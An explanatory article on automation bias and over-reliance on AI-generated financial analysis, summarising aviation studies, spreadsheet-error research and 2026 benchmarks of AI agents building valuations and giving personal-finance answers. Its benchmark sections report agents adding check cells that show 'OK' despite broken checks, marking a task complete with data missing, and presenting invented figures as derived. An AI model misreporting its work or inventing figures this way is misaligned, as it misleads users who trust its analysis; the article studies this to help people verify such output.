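# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI-generated financial analysis, and how non-experts can verify it

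## What are automation bias and an AI-generated financial analysis?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including evidence that the suggestion is wrong. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and it can also affect someone who asks an AI model what a company is worth. An AI-generated financial analysis is a valuation, a piece of company research or an investment recommendation that an AI model has calculated or written. It often goes directly to non-experts, who can use a calculator and a spreadsheet but have no training in finance or financial modelling.

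Definitions of automation bias vary slightly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as users' tendency to rely too much on AI systems. This definition combines a habit of mind with its result, although either can occur without the other. A biased user may still reach the right answer because the system happened to be right, and someone may accept a wrong answer without being biased if no evidence against it was available.

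### Commission errors and omission errors

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on five studies, distinguishes two errors that automation bias can produce. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. For example, an investor makes a commission error if they accept the claim in an AI-written note that a company has no debt, despite seeing $40m of debt on its balance sheet. They make an omission error if they miss a broken formula in an AI-built spreadsheet because the file came with no warning.

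The first of the five studies measured both. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. The eight flights included 100 events that required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response; the others had only the gauges and map. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, giving no prompt for six and a wrong directive for the other six. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

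The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events without a prompt, while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (about 65%) of the six wrong directives, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six.

These students expected the aid to make mistakes. On average they guessed that it caught about 81% of events, when it actually caught 94%. They still followed its wrong directives, which suggests that a general warning that a system makes mistakes gives little protection.

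The aid nevertheless did more good than harm overall. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students, because the aid was right so often. The abstract of the journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), instead reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the six events without a prompt, but not of the totals in the NASA report. Those totals do not support the conclusion that people are better off without automated help.

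Professional training did not remove the problem. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described simulated flights in which researchers reminded pilots beforehand that five other indicators were available to help diagnose an engine fire. When a false engine-fire message appeared, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, though they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

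Simple instructions to check also had little effect. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared students working alone with students working in pairs, told some that they must verify every directive, and showed half of them the word "Verify" beside the directives. None of this reduced commission errors. Explicitly teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

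### Why monitoring is a hard job to leave to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had given a reason to expect such results more than a decade earlier. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses power stations, chemical plants and flight decks, where designers had given the routine work to computers and kept a human operator to watch them and take over when something went wrong. She argued that this arrangement leaves the operator with work that people do badly.

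Part of the difficulty, she noted from earlier vigilance research, is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem gets worse when a system has worked well for a long time, because operators stop monitoring it.

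The deeper difficulty is that the operator lacks the knowledge to check the computer properly. A company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot recompute decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asked whose decision should prevail when the two differ, if human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with. She called the monitor's task impossible. Skill also fades without practice, and she reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

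*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a retrospective with case studies from three fields, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable since 1983 but that the ironies remained.

Bainbridge's argument about attention applies only partly to a person reading a valuation, who can spend an evening on a spreadsheet, whereas a plant operator may have only seconds. The argument about knowledge applies with more force, because the non-expert never had the skill that the operator was losing. Bainbridge suggested that where a person must monitor the details, the computer should use methods the person can follow, even if these are less efficient, so that the person can trace a disputed decision back through its steps. A valuation can meet that condition if its formulas are visible, but not if it gives only a price target.

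### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

Automation bias is a tendency, and whether it did any damage in a given case depends on what the user did and whether the AI's output was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who received AI advice, describes the usual way to classify these cases. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

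| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table classifies single decisions, so a person can score well without exercising judgement. Someone who accepts every output of a system that is right nine times in ten will land in an "appropriate" cell nine times in ten without checking anything. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis distinguish compliance from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. In most of the experiments they review, people give their own answer first, then see the AI's answer and can revise theirs. Researchers can then count how often, when the two initially disagreed, the person switched to a correct answer or kept one.

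When the answer is a number, such as a share value, people can also revise it only part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists among the standard measures of reliance. It is the distance a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between the two. If an investor first values a share at $10, sees an AI valuation of $20 and settles on $14, the weight of advice is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. Like the rate of acceptance, it measures how much people rely on advice, but not whether they should have.

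Valuations raise a further problem because no one can look up the right value of a company. A more suitable comparison, from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), is whether the AI's advice is better than, similar to or worse than the answer the person would have reached alone. Under-reliance therefore has to include rejecting an imperfect output that is still better than one's own judgement, as when an investor throws out an AI valuation in favour of a worse hunch.

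*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, argues that over-reliance is worse than under-reliance. A worker who rejects a correct answer still has her training, supervisor and colleagues to fall back on, but if she acts on a wrong answer, she may give the wrong dose. Under-reliance can be deadly too. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate diagnosis from an AI system. Whether over-reliance is worse depends on what the person falls back on, and an investor with no training, no adviser and a tip from a friend has a much poorer fallback than a health worker with a supervisor.

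Under-reliance also has a psychological tendency behind it, which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). People often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm even when the algorithm forecasts better. The researchers found the aversion especially strong in people who had watched the algorithm perform, even if they had seen it beat the human, because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. This aversion may make businesses' forecasts less accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. A survey cannot show that the algorithms caused the difference, since firms that adopt them may also be better run.

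Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur in the same person. An investor may accept ten AI valuations without looking at the formulas, find a blunder in the eleventh, and then refuse to look at any more. Yet one blunder is weak evidence about whether the next valuation will be more accurate than a guess.

### What the AI hands over

AI-generated financial analysis comes in three main forms. One is the spreadsheet model, a file of linked cells that turns inputs and assumptions about a company or investment into forecasts or a value. An AI model may build one as an agent, meaning that it uses tools to work through many steps, such as reading the company's reports, entering figures and writing formulas. The user can click on a cell to see how its value was calculated, unless the cell contains a hard-coded number, which is a figure typed in where a formula or a labelled input should be.

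A research note describes a company's business, results and prospects in prose, perhaps with a table or a target price, and usually does not show its calculations. A recommendation is shorter, such as to buy a share, sell a fund, or put 60% of the savings in one place and 40% in another. It also depends on facts about the user that no company report contains, such as when they will need the money and how large a loss they could bear.

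Each form of analysis has the same four parts. Source data, such as last year's cash flow and the amount of debt, come from company reports. Assumptions about growth and risk extend those data into the future. A calculation combines the two, and a conclusion turns the result into something to act on. An error in any part carries through to the conclusion, even if the later arithmetic is correct. A spreadsheet can show the user all four parts, a note shows some of them, and a recommendation sometimes shows only the conclusion.

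### A small valuation, step by step

A discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation shows the whole chain in a few lines. It converts a business's future cash into today's money and adds it up. In this example, an invented company will produce $10m of cash next year, after running costs, taxes and investment but before payments to lenders. The forecast assumes that this cash grows by 5% a year until year 5 and by 3% a year forever after. The company owes $40m, holds $10m in cash and has 10m shares.

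Each year's cash flow is the previous one multiplied by 1.05, so year 2 brings $10.5m and year 5 about $12.16m. These sums cannot simply go into one total, because money that arrives later is worth less. A buyer could invest elsewhere in the meantime, and the forecast cash may never arrive. The discount rate expresses both points as a yearly return, in this case 9%. The formula is:

present value = cash flow ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

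For year 1 this gives $10m ÷ 1.09 = $9.17m. The result is easy to check in reverse, since $9.17m invested today at 9% grows to $10m in a year. For year 2 the divisor is 1.09 × 1.09, and each later year adds another factor of 1.09. The table does the same step by multiplying each year's amount by a discount factor, 1 ÷ 1.09^years, which is the value today of one dollar in that year.

| Year | Cash flow ($m) | Discount factor | Value today ($m) |
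|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.9174 | 9.17 |
| 2 | 10.50 | 0.8417 | 8.84 |
| 3 | 11.03 | 0.7722 | 8.51 |
| 4 | 11.58 | 0.7084 | 8.20 |
| 5 | 12.16 | 0.6499 | 7.90 |

The five forecast years are worth $42.6m today.

The company will not close after year 5, and nobody can list every later year one by one. The terminal value stands for all of them. When cash grows at a constant rate for ever, the endless sum shrinks to a short formula:

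terminal value at the end of year 5 = cash flow in year 6 ÷ (discount rate − long-run growth rate)

Cash flow in year 6 is $12.16m × 1.03 = $12.52m. Dividing this by the discount rate minus the growth rate, 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, gives a value of $208.7m at the end of year 5. A buyer who pays that price earns 9% a year. In the first year, a 9% return is $18.8m, made up of $12.5m in cash from the business and a 3% rise in its value, or $6.3m. The return is also 9% in every later year. The formula works only if the growth rate is below the discount rate. As the two rates approach each other, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the value grows without limit.

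The $208.7m is still a value in year-5 money, so it needs discounting by five years: $208.7m × 0.6499 = $135.6m. Adding the forecast years gives the value of the whole business:

$42.6m + $135.6m = $178.2m

The terminal value, which covers the years that the forecast does not list individually, makes up 76% of that total.

Lenders have a claim on the business before shareholders do. Subtracting the $40m of debt and adding the $10m of cash leaves $148.2m for shareholders. An analyst would do this in one step by subtracting net debt (debt minus cash), which is $30m. Dividing by 10m shares gives $14.82 a share.

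In this example, the debt, the cash and the number of shares are source data that anyone can check against the company's accounts. The growth rates and the discount rate are assumptions, and two careful analysts could disagree about them. Changing only the discount rate, from 9% to 8%, raises the estimated value to $18.42 a share, and the arithmetic is correct in both versions. If the share trades at $16, it looks overpriced at a 9% discount rate and underpriced at 8%.

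## How often are financial models built by AI wrong, and in what ways?

Careful analysts can choose different discount rates, so a test of whether a financial model is wrong has to fix the assumptions first. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) does this with MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which an AI agent builds a spreadsheet model from scratch. The agent starts with a workbook containing instructions, assumptions and questions that each have one correct answer. The tasks include professional work, such as discounted cash flow valuations, and household calculations, such as whether to rent or buy a home. The researchers estimate that the longest task would take 33 hours for a person with at least three years of modelling experience.

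The test covered more than 20 agents, each combining an AI model with a product that runs it, such as a chat website, a coding tool or an Excel add-in. The models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks, and many passed none.

A workbook passes only if its numbers are right and it meets professional standards. Agents did much better when graded on the numbers alone. The top agents solved most of the Easy tasks. The best agent got every answer right on 59% of tasks rated Medium or harder, and on nine of the 20 Hard tasks (45%). With so few Hard tasks, one more success would have raised that last figure by five points.

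These figures count whole tasks, and one wrong answer is enough to fail a task. Some tasks have more than 100 questions. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each of 130 answers right, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all 130 right only 27% of the time (0.99^130). In a real spreadsheet the mistakes are related, since one wrong cell feeds many others. So the 59% means that about four workbooks in ten had at least one wrong or missing result, not that 41% of the figures in the workbooks were wrong. The user would not know which workbooks had the errors.

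Accuracy depended on the kind of task as well as its difficulty. Most agents got all or nearly all answers right on tasks with well-known rules, such as pricing a bond, comparing a budget with actual spending or calculating financial ratios. This was true even for some Hard tasks, including a logistics exercise on which every agent's answers were correct.

### Why a correct answer can still fail

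The standard for a pass has 129 criteria, and 105 to 126 of them apply to any one task. A workbook passes if all its final answers are correct and it breaks no more than one of the 12 most important criteria, two of the next 41, three of the next 52 and two of the remaining 24. The agents received a page of house rules, like those a firm gives its staff, but did not see the criteria.

Many criteria concern appearance, such as whether numbers are right-aligned, and a non-expert who wants to know what a company is worth can ignore them. Others affect whether anyone can use or check the model. One requires a single cell for the starting date, so that changing it shifts the whole forecast. Another requires each assumption to have a source that a reader can find. Answers must also come from formulas, because nobody can tell whether a hard-coded number came from the model or from somewhere else.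 For a non-expert, then, a fair figure lies between the 16%, which depends partly on appearance, and the 59%, which includes correct workbooks that are very hard to check. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 solved one Hard task correctly, but with nested formulas spread over roughly 150,000 cells.

Partial scores are a poor guide to reliability. Poeltl and colleagues also scored each workbook out of 100 based on the criteria it met. Fable 5.1, run in Anthropic's coding tool at its highest effort setting, averaged 90.1. Correct final answers account for only about 10 points, so a workbook whose only fault was a wrong valuation would also score about 90. Returning the starting file unchanged would score about 50.

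The same AI model had very different pass rates in different products, but the product had little effect on whether its numbers were right. The Excel add-ins more often failed to give sources for assumptions or explain formulas in notes than the same models did on the chat websites. Someone working in Excel may therefore get equally accurate numbers but less help checking them.

OpenAI and Anthropic helped to fund the benchmark, and their models did best on it. The funding is a bigger concern for comparisons with competitors' models than for the overall pass rates, which were low even for the funders' models. The researchers have published all the tasks and solutions so that others can repeat the test. An AI judge graded most of the criteria, though it agreed with human experts on about 96% of its verdicts. The accuracy figures do not depend on the judge, because a fixed rule compared each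 final answer with the correct one. Each agent attempted each task only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

### Where the wrong numbers come from

Poeltl and colleagues examined every attempt with a wrong final answer and sorted the attempts by cause.

| Cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | The model pays staff their full monthly salary twice a month |
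| Lack of professional judgement | 28% | The model compares a profit that includes other income with a budget figure that excludes it |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | The answer cells are blank, or show an error once Excel recalculates |
| Implementation errors | 11% | The model treats a payroll-tax payment as money coming in |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | The share of customers using a product grows past 100% |

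When an AI misreads an instruction, the error is hard to notice because the rest of the model is consistent with it. If a model counts a $4,000 monthly salary twice a month, for example, the yearly cost is $96,000 instead of $48,000. The monthly figures still add up to the yearly total, the cost still reduces profit and cash, and the balance sheet still balances. In another task, agents used simple interest where the instructions asked for the Canadian compound method. The arithmetic is correct either way, but on $100,000 at 6% over five years, simple interest comes to $30,000, while compounding twice a year, as is usual for Canadian mortgages, gives about $34,400.

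Errors of professional judgement occur when instructions omit something a trained person would know. In one case, agents repaid a company's debt only from its cash, although it also had an unused credit line committed by a bank. The agents weren't told to use the credit line, but an expert would have used it by default. A non-expert would struggle to catch this kind of error, but could more easily catch a misread instruction because they know what they asked for.

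Implementation errors are mistakes in building the model despite clear instructions. For example, one agent modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 and so left out the last interest payment. Failing to check whether a result made sense was the rarest cause of error, but it had one of the largest effects. One agent let the share of customers grow past 100% and estimated a market about 50 times too large.

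As agents improve, a larger share of their errors comes from misreading and poor judgement. These caused 85% of wrong attempts by the 12 agents that ran Claude and GPT models, compared with 52% for the eight weaker agents, which ran models from Google, SpaceXAI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Errors in building or delivering the workbook caused 13% and 47% respectively. Poeltl and colleagues found that the stronger agents made about as many errors of reading and judgement as the weaker ones but far fewer building errors, so they made fewer errors overall.

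In a hypothetical example, a weaker and a stronger agent each fail 40 tasks through misreading or poor judgement and one for lack of a sense check. The weaker agent fails another 36 through building or delivery errors, and the stronger one fails only six that way. Misreading and poor judgement then account for 52% of the weaker agent's 77 failures and 85% of the stronger agent's 47.

Some checks test only arithmetic, such as adding up a column again, looking for error messages or confirming that the balance sheet balances. These can find some of the six building errors in the example, but few or none of the other 40. They can miss a wrong number of payments, for instance, because a schedule adds up whether it has 45 payments or 46. As agents get better at building spreadsheets, correct arithmetic becomes weaker evidence that the answer is right.

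### A company modelled day by day

Almost every agent got the model wrong in a task called DayMonthYear, although the individual steps were simple. The agent must forecast a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement for each of 3,653 days, value the company with a DCF and answer 130 questions. Poeltl and colleagues rated the task Medium-Hard and estimated that it would take a person about nine hours.

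Some of the difficulty comes from the calendar. The instructions give certain costs as a daily average, although the company pays them only from Monday to Friday. A cost that averages $100 a day comes to $700 a week, so the model should show $140 for each weekday. Entering $100 instead gives a total of $500 a week and makes every later cash balance too high. Months also differ in length. A cost of $100 a day is $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, so dividing the yearly total by 12 gives the wrong figure for both.

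The valuation date is also easy to get wrong. Used in the obvious way, Excel's present value function gives the company's value on 31 December 2026, but the task requires its value on 20 July 2027, 201 days later. At the 9% discount rate used in the small valuation above, 201 days add about 4.9% to the value. A business worth $178.2m on the earlier date would be worth about $186.9m on the later one if it paid nothing out in between, and a reader who saw only the lower figure would have no reason to doubt it.

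The discount rate in this task depends on the value of the shares, which is what the DCF is supposed to produce. The rate is a weighted average cost of capital (WACC), which averages the returns that lenders and shareholders require, weighted by the value of the debt and of the shares. The usual solution is to guess the value of the shares, calculate the discount rate, use it to recalculate the value, and repeat until the two values agree. If a guess of $60m leads to a value of $80m, that is not yet the answer, because the discount rate used to calculate it still assumes $60m.

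Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, answered all 130 questions correctly. Seven agents misread the same question, which asked how much cash had moved through share capital. They gave the total balance of share capital, $933.6m, instead of the correct answer, $26.4m. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working in its Excel add-in, built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, so its cash was off by about $47m. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 made the task smaller by modelling 120 months instead of 3,653 days.

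The one correct workbook still did not pass, because it had hard-coded dates and a fixed ten-year forecast, and it broke when the user changed important inputs substantially. These faults violated two of the most important criteria, and the rule allows only one violation. They would also affect a non-expert who wanted to know what happens to the value if growth is much slower than expected.

### Built-in checks that show "OK"

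Nearly every agent added a sheet of checks to its workbook, usually with a summary cell showing whether they all passed. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, this cell showed "OK" even though some of the checks were broken. A non-expert who saw it might reasonably conclude that the model was sound.

An attempt by SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 shows the mechanism. Each row of its check sheet was meant to show whether one test had passed, and the summary cell contained this formula:

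IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30, "FAIL")=0, "OK", "FAIL")

The formula in the summary cell counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. If a faulty formula stops a check from running, the check's cell contains an error such as #VALUE! instead, which the summary formula doesn't count. The summary cell would therefore show "OK" even if every check had crashed.

Other agents had similar faults. A summary sheet from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 displayed "ALL CHECKS PASS" even though the debt calculations contained errors. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash often gave the summary cell a fixed colour, so it could not turn red if a check failed.

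Checks that work can also be too weak to find errors. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always does, so the test could not fail. More commonly, agents compared their results with other figures in the same workbook. This can show that the workbook is internally consistent, but if the agent misread the instructions, both sets of figures contain the mistake. Fable 5.1 was a partial exception in Anthropic's coding tool and in Claude Cowork, where it often tested results such as profit margins against an outside range, though it sometimes derived the range from the financial model's own inputs.

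A workbook's overall look is no better a guide to whether its answers are right. Agents usually delivered complete files with working formulas, clear sheet names and a cover page explaining the model's purpose, even on the hardest tasks, where more of the answers were wrong.

### When the agent must also find the data

MBABench-2.0 gives the agent its inputs, but people who ask an AI system to value a listed company often expect it to find the inputs itself, which creates more opportunities for error. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of work in April 2026 with older models. Its 100 tasks come from the daily work of junior investment bankers and took people five hours each on average. The agents searched company filings and market data, then produced spreadsheets, slides and memos.

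The researchers tested nine models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best. Bankers rated a set of the outputs on a five-point scale and judged that none was ready to send without changes. The researchers also listed requirements for each task and marked some as critical, meaning that a client would not accept an output that failed one. GPT-5.4's outputs met every critical requirement in 2% of tasks.

Lau and colleagues then applied a more lenient standard, counting an output as acceptable if bankers thought it needed light edits at most. They worked out which score on the list of requirements best matched that judgement, and GPT-5.4 exceeded it in 16% of tasks. When they ran each task three times, it exceeded the score on all three runs in 13% of tasks.

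The 16% results from BankerToolBench and MBABench-2.0 match by coincidence. In BankerToolBench, 16% is the share of tasks with an output close enough to finished that a banker could correct it quickly, so a passing output may still contain a wrong figure. In MBABench-2.0, it is the share of workbooks with every answer right and few breaches of professional convention. Because the tasks also differ and no model was tested on both, the match does not show that AI systems failed to improve between April and October 2026.

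Some errors in BankerToolBench could not have occurred in a test that supplies the inputs. Lau and colleagues sorted the failed steps in GPT-5.4's work into four groups. Faulty code and formulas made up 41%, and reasoning errors 27%. In another 18%, the agent gave up on finding data. In one case, it sent the same request for a company filing more than ten times, ignored an error message that suggested another method, and reported the task as complete with data missing. In the remaining 13%, it filled gaps with invented figures, such as an offer price with no source, and presented them as properly derived.

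The reasoning errors were often failures of basic financial knowledge. In a merger model, GPT-5.4 added $75m of expected cost savings to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. Profit might be the same either way, but revenue would be $75m too high, which would inflate figures based on it, such as a valuation using a multiple of sales.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced spreadsheets that looked good, but most of the key values were hard-coded, so changing the discount rate does not update the valuation. The agents in MBABench-2.0 usually connected their calculations with working formulas, which suggests that newer AI models have improved at this. However, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still often typed figures into the summary sheet, where they do not update when the rest of the spreadsheet changes.

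Scores rose when the researchers added to their requests the banking definitions and conventions that an experienced banker would know, and rose again when they described the expected format. Non-experts usually cannot write such detailed requests, so these results may overstate what they would get from the same models.

Handshake AI, which made BankerToolBench, has a commercial interest in the findings. It runs a network of professionals who produce material for testing and training AI models, and the paper concludes that more training on banking data could improve the models considerably. The company has published the tasks and grading lists, so others can check the results.

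### How people's spreadsheets compare

Neither benchmark shows whether a person would have done better. Poeltl and colleagues chose not to report a human pass rate because it would depend on people's experience, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. This is a good reason not to treat any one human score as the standard, but the most useful comparison is still missing. Older research on spreadsheets built by people partly fills this gap, and its results are not reassuring.

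Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of their cells contained an error. That is close to the rate for other careful mental work, such as programming, where studies of professionals found errors in about 2% to 4% of lines of code. Panko also gathered inspections of 85 spreadsheets in real use, which found errors in 94% of them. Commercial auditors did most of these inspections and spent several days on each spreadsheet.

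A low error rate per cell and a high error rate per spreadsheet are compatible, because a spreadsheet has many cells. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, gives the formula:

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a share p of formulas are wrong, the chance that a model with n different formulas has at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The small valuation in the previous section needs about a dozen different formulas. At Panko's error rate of 3.9%, its chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961^12, or 38%. With 100 formulas, the chance is 98%. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, which is only roughly true.

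The 94% figure depends heavily on how thoroughly the inspectors checked. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) combined seven audits covering 367 spreadsheets and found errors in only 24%, though the most recent audits, which mostly used better methods, found them in at least 86%. The figure also depends on which spreadsheets are audited. Pryor points out that auditors may see more of the files that someone already suspects, or more of the important ones that have already had careful attention.

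An error may also have no effect on the results. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations, asked their developers to confirm each error, and then corrected it to see what changed. Nine had no errors. The other 16 had 117 between them, of which 47 had no effect, often because a formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right value. Most of the rest changed the affected figure by less than 10%. Four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error was over $100m.

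This is a much milder picture than Panko's, and it may be too mild. In an earlier audit of 50 spreadsheets, Powell and his colleagues found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, but *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that they spent an average of only 3.25 hours on each file and may have missed some. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that data from two heads of spreadsheet auditing suggested that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a serious error, or "show stopper". So nearly all spreadsheets could contain errors even if few contain disastrous ones.

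These percentages aren't directly comparable with the results for AI, because the audits of human-built spreadsheets searched whole files for any error, while MBABench-2.0 checked only the answers to its questions and would miss a wrong cell that didn't affect them. An auditor who applied Panko's standard to the AI-built workbooks might find errors in many that had all their answers right. Many of the human-built spreadsheets in the 94% with errors may also have given the right final result.

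People and the strongest AI agents both seem to make more mistakes in setting up a problem than in arithmetic. In one experiment that Panko describes, 45% of people's errors were in logic, including gaps in their knowledge of the subject, 31% were omissions and 23% were mechanical slips such as typing mistakes. In another, people calculated the cost of walls that each took two people three eight-hour days to build. That is 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour per wall, but many participants left out one of the three numbers. Leaving out the number of people gives 24 hours, which is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct.

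Auditors also struggle to find such errors. Powell and colleagues expected from the start that the spreadsheet alone would not let them find mistakes in how someone had framed a problem, although these may be the most serious. They also could not practically check most of the input data, because few of the files recorded its source.

Non-experts who build a financial model themselves instead of relying on AI often make errors too. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) reports that 51% of the spreadsheets people built in experiments contained errors, even though at least one of the tasks was deliberately simple and needed no specialist knowledge. Business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development were not significantly more accurate than those with little or none. The best AI agents solved most of the Easy tasks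 in MBABench-2.0, so for a small calculation with clear instructions they are probably more accurate than a non-expert working alone, although none of these studies gave both the same task. On the Hard tasks, even the best agent was wrong more than half the time, and a non-expert could not be expected to do better.

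## How reliable are AI-written investment research and advice?

Testers can fix the assumptions in a spreadsheet task and compare each answer with the correct one. Research notes and recommendations are harder to grade because testers must also judge whether they omit important facts or take too little account of the client's circumstances. They can also contain wrong facts or change in response to irrelevant material. Forecasts are hard to test on past data because a model can look skilful when its training data already included the outcomes.

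### Wrong and missing facts

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 AI models on 121 questions about UK personal finance, including pensions, tax, debt and savings. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, Saturn assigned the testing in July 2026 to an experienced paraplanner, someone who prepares the research behind a financial adviser's recommendations. Each model answered every question five times, because its answers can vary, producing more than 10,000 answers in total. The 17 models still in use at the time met the study's standard in 43% of their answers. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the detailed results.

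| Questions or models | Answers that met the standard |
|---|---|
| All questions, 17 current models | 43% |
| Easiest questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 54% |
| Hard questions (several parts, interacting tax rules, precise figures) | 12% |
| Free models | 37% |
| Paid models | 51% |
| Best model (Claude Opus 5 with reasoning), all questions | 61% |
| Best model, hard questions | 33% |

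Some models failed on 99% of the hard questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026).

An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. As with the spreadsheet tasks that had many questions, a model could therefore get most of the items right and still fail often.

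Most of the failures were omissions. In 18.4% of failures, the answer left out a figure, limit or deadline, and in another 37.1% it was incomplete in some other way. Together, these made up 55.5% of failures, or about 32% of all answers. Roughly another quarter of all answers failed for other reasons. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures, or about one in 29 of all answers, and out-of-date guidance for 2.3% of failures.

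The 57% failure rate therefore overstates how often the models said something false, but an omission can do as much harm as a false statement. One free model advised a person with several debts to repay those with the highest interest rates first, but did not mention that unpaid rent or council tax can have far worse consequences than an unpaid credit card. This advice is common and often sensible, so the reader would see nothing wrong with the answer.

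The false statements included an invented rule that student loan repayments stop when a graduate leaves the UK for good. Moving abroad can raise the monthly repayments, according to Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money*. Another model gave a borrower the false answer that a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score. A wrong answer about pensions could have led to a tax charge of up to £17,500.

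Saturn sells AI software to UK financial advice firms, which stand to gain if people distrust free chatbots. Saturn also set the questions and the standard, and both affect the score. The result still matters, because a client would expect an adviser to mention the essential points. But it does not show that people should avoid chatbots, which depends on how well an adviser, a search engine or the person alone would do against the same standard. Because of the topics covered, the result is also better evidence about household decisions than about research on companies.

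Results from other tests differ widely, partly because the tests measure different things. Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* reports that PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site, gave ChatGPT 82 out of 100 for clarity, relevance and accuracy, but found major discrepancies in the accuracy of prices across the five chatbots it tested. A score that rewards clarity and gives partial credit will be higher than one that fails an answer for a single omission.

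PLANADVISER's *Popular AI Chatbots Struggle With Estate Planning, but Pass CFA Exams* reports that chatbots did well on an exam for professional financial analysts, but that four free chatbots in a separate study gave misleading answers to common estate-planning questions. The company behind the estate-planning study, like Saturn, sells software to advisers. Still, both results could easily be true, because exam questions include the relevant facts, while people asking about their own affairs often don't know which facts to give.

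### Advice that depends on one fact about the client

A recommendation can be factually correct but unsuitable for the client. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether AI models use all the information a client gives them. The study used 1,000 profiles of imaginary clients, with details such as age, income, savings, debt, number of dependants, investment timeline and tolerance for risk. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, including savings accounts, bonds, index funds and cryptocurrency.

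Each detail in the profiles varied almost independently of the others. Among real people, age and savings tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which one influenced the advice. In these profiles, a 30-year-old was about as likely as a 60-year-old to have large savings, so the researchers could separate the two effects.

Ross and Lo then trained a simple statistical model to predict the AI's allocations from the client's details. When its predictions were accurate, they used it to estimate how much weight each detail carried. They measured concentration by squaring each detail's share of the weight and adding the results:

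concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

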